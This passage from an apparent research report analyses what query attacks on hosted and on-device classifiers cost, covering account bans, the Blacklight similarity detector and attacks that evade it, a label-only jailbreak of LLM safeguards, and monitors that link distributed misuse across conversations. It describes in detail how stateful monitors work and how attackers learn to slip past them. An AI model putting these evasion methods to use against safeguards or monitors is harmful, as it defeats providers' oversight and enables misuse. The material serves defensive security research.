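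The stealthier version gets fewer queries flagged because it searches for the decision boundary differently. Suppose 1,000 small steps separate an accepted image from the forbidden one. A binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, but roughly half of them land on the forbidden side and get flagged. Moving one step at a time from the accepted image can take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last gets flagged. Searching in coarse steps and then in fine ones takes at most about 64 queries, of which at most two get flagged.

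This trade can be a bad one. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries, 953 of which were flagged. The stealthiest variant cut the flagged queries to about 610 but raised the unflagged ones from about 800 to 1.1 million. At $1 per thousand, the extra queries cost about $1,130 and save the attacker 49 accounts, so the variant saves money only if an account costs more than $23. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) makes the same criticism of stealthy attacks and proposes methods that weigh the costs of both flagged and unflagged queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

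Square Attack looks much less attractive on this measure. It starts from the forbidden image and stops as soon as the classifier accepts an altered version, so every query but the last gets flagged. An attack of 73 queries would use up 11 accounts. Square Attack also needs scores, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical service would return them.

With language models, too, getting caught can cost an attacker far more than the queries do. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports a label-only attack on two deployed safeguards, run from accounts exempt from bans. It took 660,000 queries and $330 against one safeguard, and 800,000 queries and $210 against the other. Many of the queries were flagged, which gave the providers a chance to act, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*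 notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. If only a tenth of the 660,000 queries drew a flag and each account survived 100 flags, an attacker would go through 660 accounts. At $30 each, the accounts would cost $19,800, or 60 times as much as the queries.

The provider of a hosted model can also shut off access for everyone. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June, after a reported jailbreak led the US government to bar foreign nationals from using the model. The severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute.

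### Spotting a trail of similar queries

A provider can't rely on flags if the target has no forbidden labels, as with a bird classifier. But most query attacks leave another trace, because the attacker sends many slightly different versions of one image. Attacks that reconstruct faces do this too, and Li and colleagues, who developed the SMILE attack, expect providers to notice the similar faces.

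Comparing each new image with millions of earlier ones pixel by pixel would be far too slow. Blacklight, a detector described by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compares short fingerprints instead:

1. Round every colour value to a coarse scale, in steps of 50 levels, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Lay the image out as one long row of numbers. Take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for large images) and turn each run into a hash, mixing in a secret number so that attackers can't predict the result.
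3. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Compare it with the fingerprints of earlier queries from all users, and flag the image if more than 25 hashes match any one of them.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and 3,053 runs of 20 consecutive values. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, so the fingerprint, which is made from hashes of the runs, stays nearly the same. Two unrelated photos share almost no hashes.

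In its original evaluation, Blacklight detected every run of the five attacks tested, on four image tasks, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of harmless images. Detection usually took two to seven queries, but 19 to 48 for Boundary Attack. When the system rejected every query it flagged, no attack finished within 100,000 queries. Opening new accounts didn't help, because Blacklight compares queries across all users. Blacklight clears its records periodically, so an attacker could pause after each rejection and resume after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest attack would take 1,092 days.

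Three years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues overturned this result in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Each rejection reveals that two queries were too similar. Their attacks use the rejections to learn how far apart queries must be, then keep them just beyond that distance. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, Square Attack's success rate rose from 0% to 84%, with an average of 173 queries. SurFree, which sees only labels, rose from 0% to 93% with 1,006 queries, and NES from 0% to 100% with 10,551.

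Feng and colleagues put the extra cost of evading such detectors at under $1 to about $18 per image. Making Blacklight stricter raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of images, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. They also tested an older detector that bans accounts but looks at each account separately. Ordinary attacks beat it by switching accounts. Square Attack needed two accounts, and HopSkipJump needed 21.

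But Blacklight only rejects queries, so the attackers could collect rejections without further penalty. If a provider also closed accounts after repeated rejections, it would be harder for attackers to learn from them.

### Monitoring in 2026

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that attackers with several accounts can still get around any defence that monitors each account separately. Detectors that look for similar images can also flag innocent customers, such as one who submits successive stills from a security camera.

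Attempts to copy a language model are harder to recognise, because the queries needn't resemble one another. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats copying as a traffic-monitoring problem: each request may look plausible, but weak signals can add up over many requests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to users who try to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its detector links the queries in a user's session into a graph and blocks the session if the pattern looks hostile. An attacker who spread the queries over many accounts would give it less evidence in each session.

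*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses that problem by linking separate conversations. In a simulation of cyberattacks split across many conversations, the linked monitor caught 65.8% of the misuse, compared with 55% for a monitor that judged each conversation alone. Both refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. The linked monitor did much better with a tenth as much background traffic. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that rate would mean refusing 14,700 of them daily, and about a third of the misuse would still get through.

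### What real attackers do

Attackers outside the laboratory seem to use simpler methods than gradients or long query searches. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

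This evidence is incomplete because the 9,000 pages were ones the detector was unsure about, which excludes any page that fooled it completely. An attack prepared offline may also leave no sign of how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they can't yet prove it. Attackers also rarely have the weights of a hosted detector, so their current behavior is weak evidence of what they would do if they had them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new cases.

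Attackers can learn little from querying some systems. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the first was meant to stop attacks at scale, including query attacks. Its decisions combined several layers and came after a delay, so a spammer couldn't easily tell which change had helped. An attacker with the weights of one model in such a system would still have to get past the other layers.

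Human time can also matter more than the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to slip phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The head of AI at the security firm Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, argued that the main expense for criminals is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example.

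An attacker could also keep the structure of a gradient attack without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might choose changes at random and keep the best. In its tests, gradients were good at finding the important positions in a file, and testing more candidates soon helped little. The weights would therefore probably save such an attacker some work.

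### Engineering costs and AI agents

Existing tools have reduced the engineering work needed for query attacks. Dreadnode, a security company, offers HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack, Square Attack and ZOO as ready-made functions. Attacking strong defences still takes expertise. A researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce UK AISI's 2026 attack, even with the institute's help. Paying a specialist for that time would cost far more than the $330 spent on queries.

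Judged roughly by expert time, open-weight language models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). This figure doesn't isolate the value of weight access, because closed systems often have filters and monitoring around the model. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which Davies attributes to developers' investment in safeguards.

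The evidence that AI agents make attacks easier is clearer for attacks that use weights. In *Claudini*, agents wrote gradient attacks on language models that beat all earlier ones, work that would otherwise have taken skilled researchers. This saved effort in designing attacks, but there is little evidence yet on how much agents help with extracting weights from a device, or with running a query attack while avoiding bans. If agents made extraction nearly effortless, readable models would lose a barrier that now protects many of them. Hosted models would lose some of the protection that bans provide if agents made it easy to manage thousands of accounts.

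### One filter in three deployments

We can separate these effects using the counterfeit-handbag filter from the start of the report. Suppose a seller wants to get 100 altered photos past it. As before, a 95% chance of success takes 5,000 queries or 50 gradient steps per photo, hosted queries cost $1 per thousand, each $30 account lasts for 500 near-identical uploads, and extracting the weights takes $2,000 of work. Setting up either attack adds $500. The seller attacks the same model wherever the filter runs.

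Each row changes one thing from the row above. The second row describes a hosted service that charges for queries but never bans anyone:

| Deployment | Queries | Lost accounts | One-off work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with bans | $500 | $30,000 | $500 | $31,000 |
| Hosted, without bans | $500 | $0 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Sealed on-device | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Readable on-device | $0 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

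The seller spends $28,500 less attacking the readable model than the watched service. Avoiding bans saves $30,000 and free queries save $500, while getting the weights costs $2,000. The weights save the seller time rather than money, because the gradient attack takes about 13 minutes, while 500,000 queries take a phone about seven hours.

That time matters more on a larger job. For 10,000 photos, the sealed phone would need 29 days, and the seller might pay $2,000 to avoid the wait. The maker could also have the protected hardware limit the sealed model to one query a second, and the original 100 photos would then take almost six days.

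Now suppose the maker hardens the filter with adversarial training and changes nothing else. Djilani and colleagues' results on a hardened ResNet-50 suggest success rates of about 4% with labels, 16% with scores and 44% with gradients. If each accepted photo earns the seller $400, the outcome for 100 photos is:

| Deployment | Photos accepted | Income | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
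| Hosted with bans, labels only | 4 | $1,600 | $31,000 | −$29,400 |
| Sealed, labels only | 4 | $1,600 | $500 | $1,100 |
| Sealed, with scores | 16 | $6,400 | $500 | $5,900 |
| Readable | 44 | $17,600 | $2,500 | $15,100 |

Unseen queries still turn a large loss into a small profit, but now the weights are worth having. The weights bring in $16,000 more than a sealed model that returns only labels, for $2,000 of extra work. More queries might not close this gap, since doubling the query budget in Djilani and colleagues' tests left the pattern unchanged. A seller who could accept more visible changes to the photos would need the weights less.

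The deployment's query price and upload limit hardly hinder a photographer checking whether the marketplace trained the filter on one of their pictures. If the filter returns scores, LiRA's 18 queries cost less than 2 cents and stay far below the limit of 500 similar uploads.
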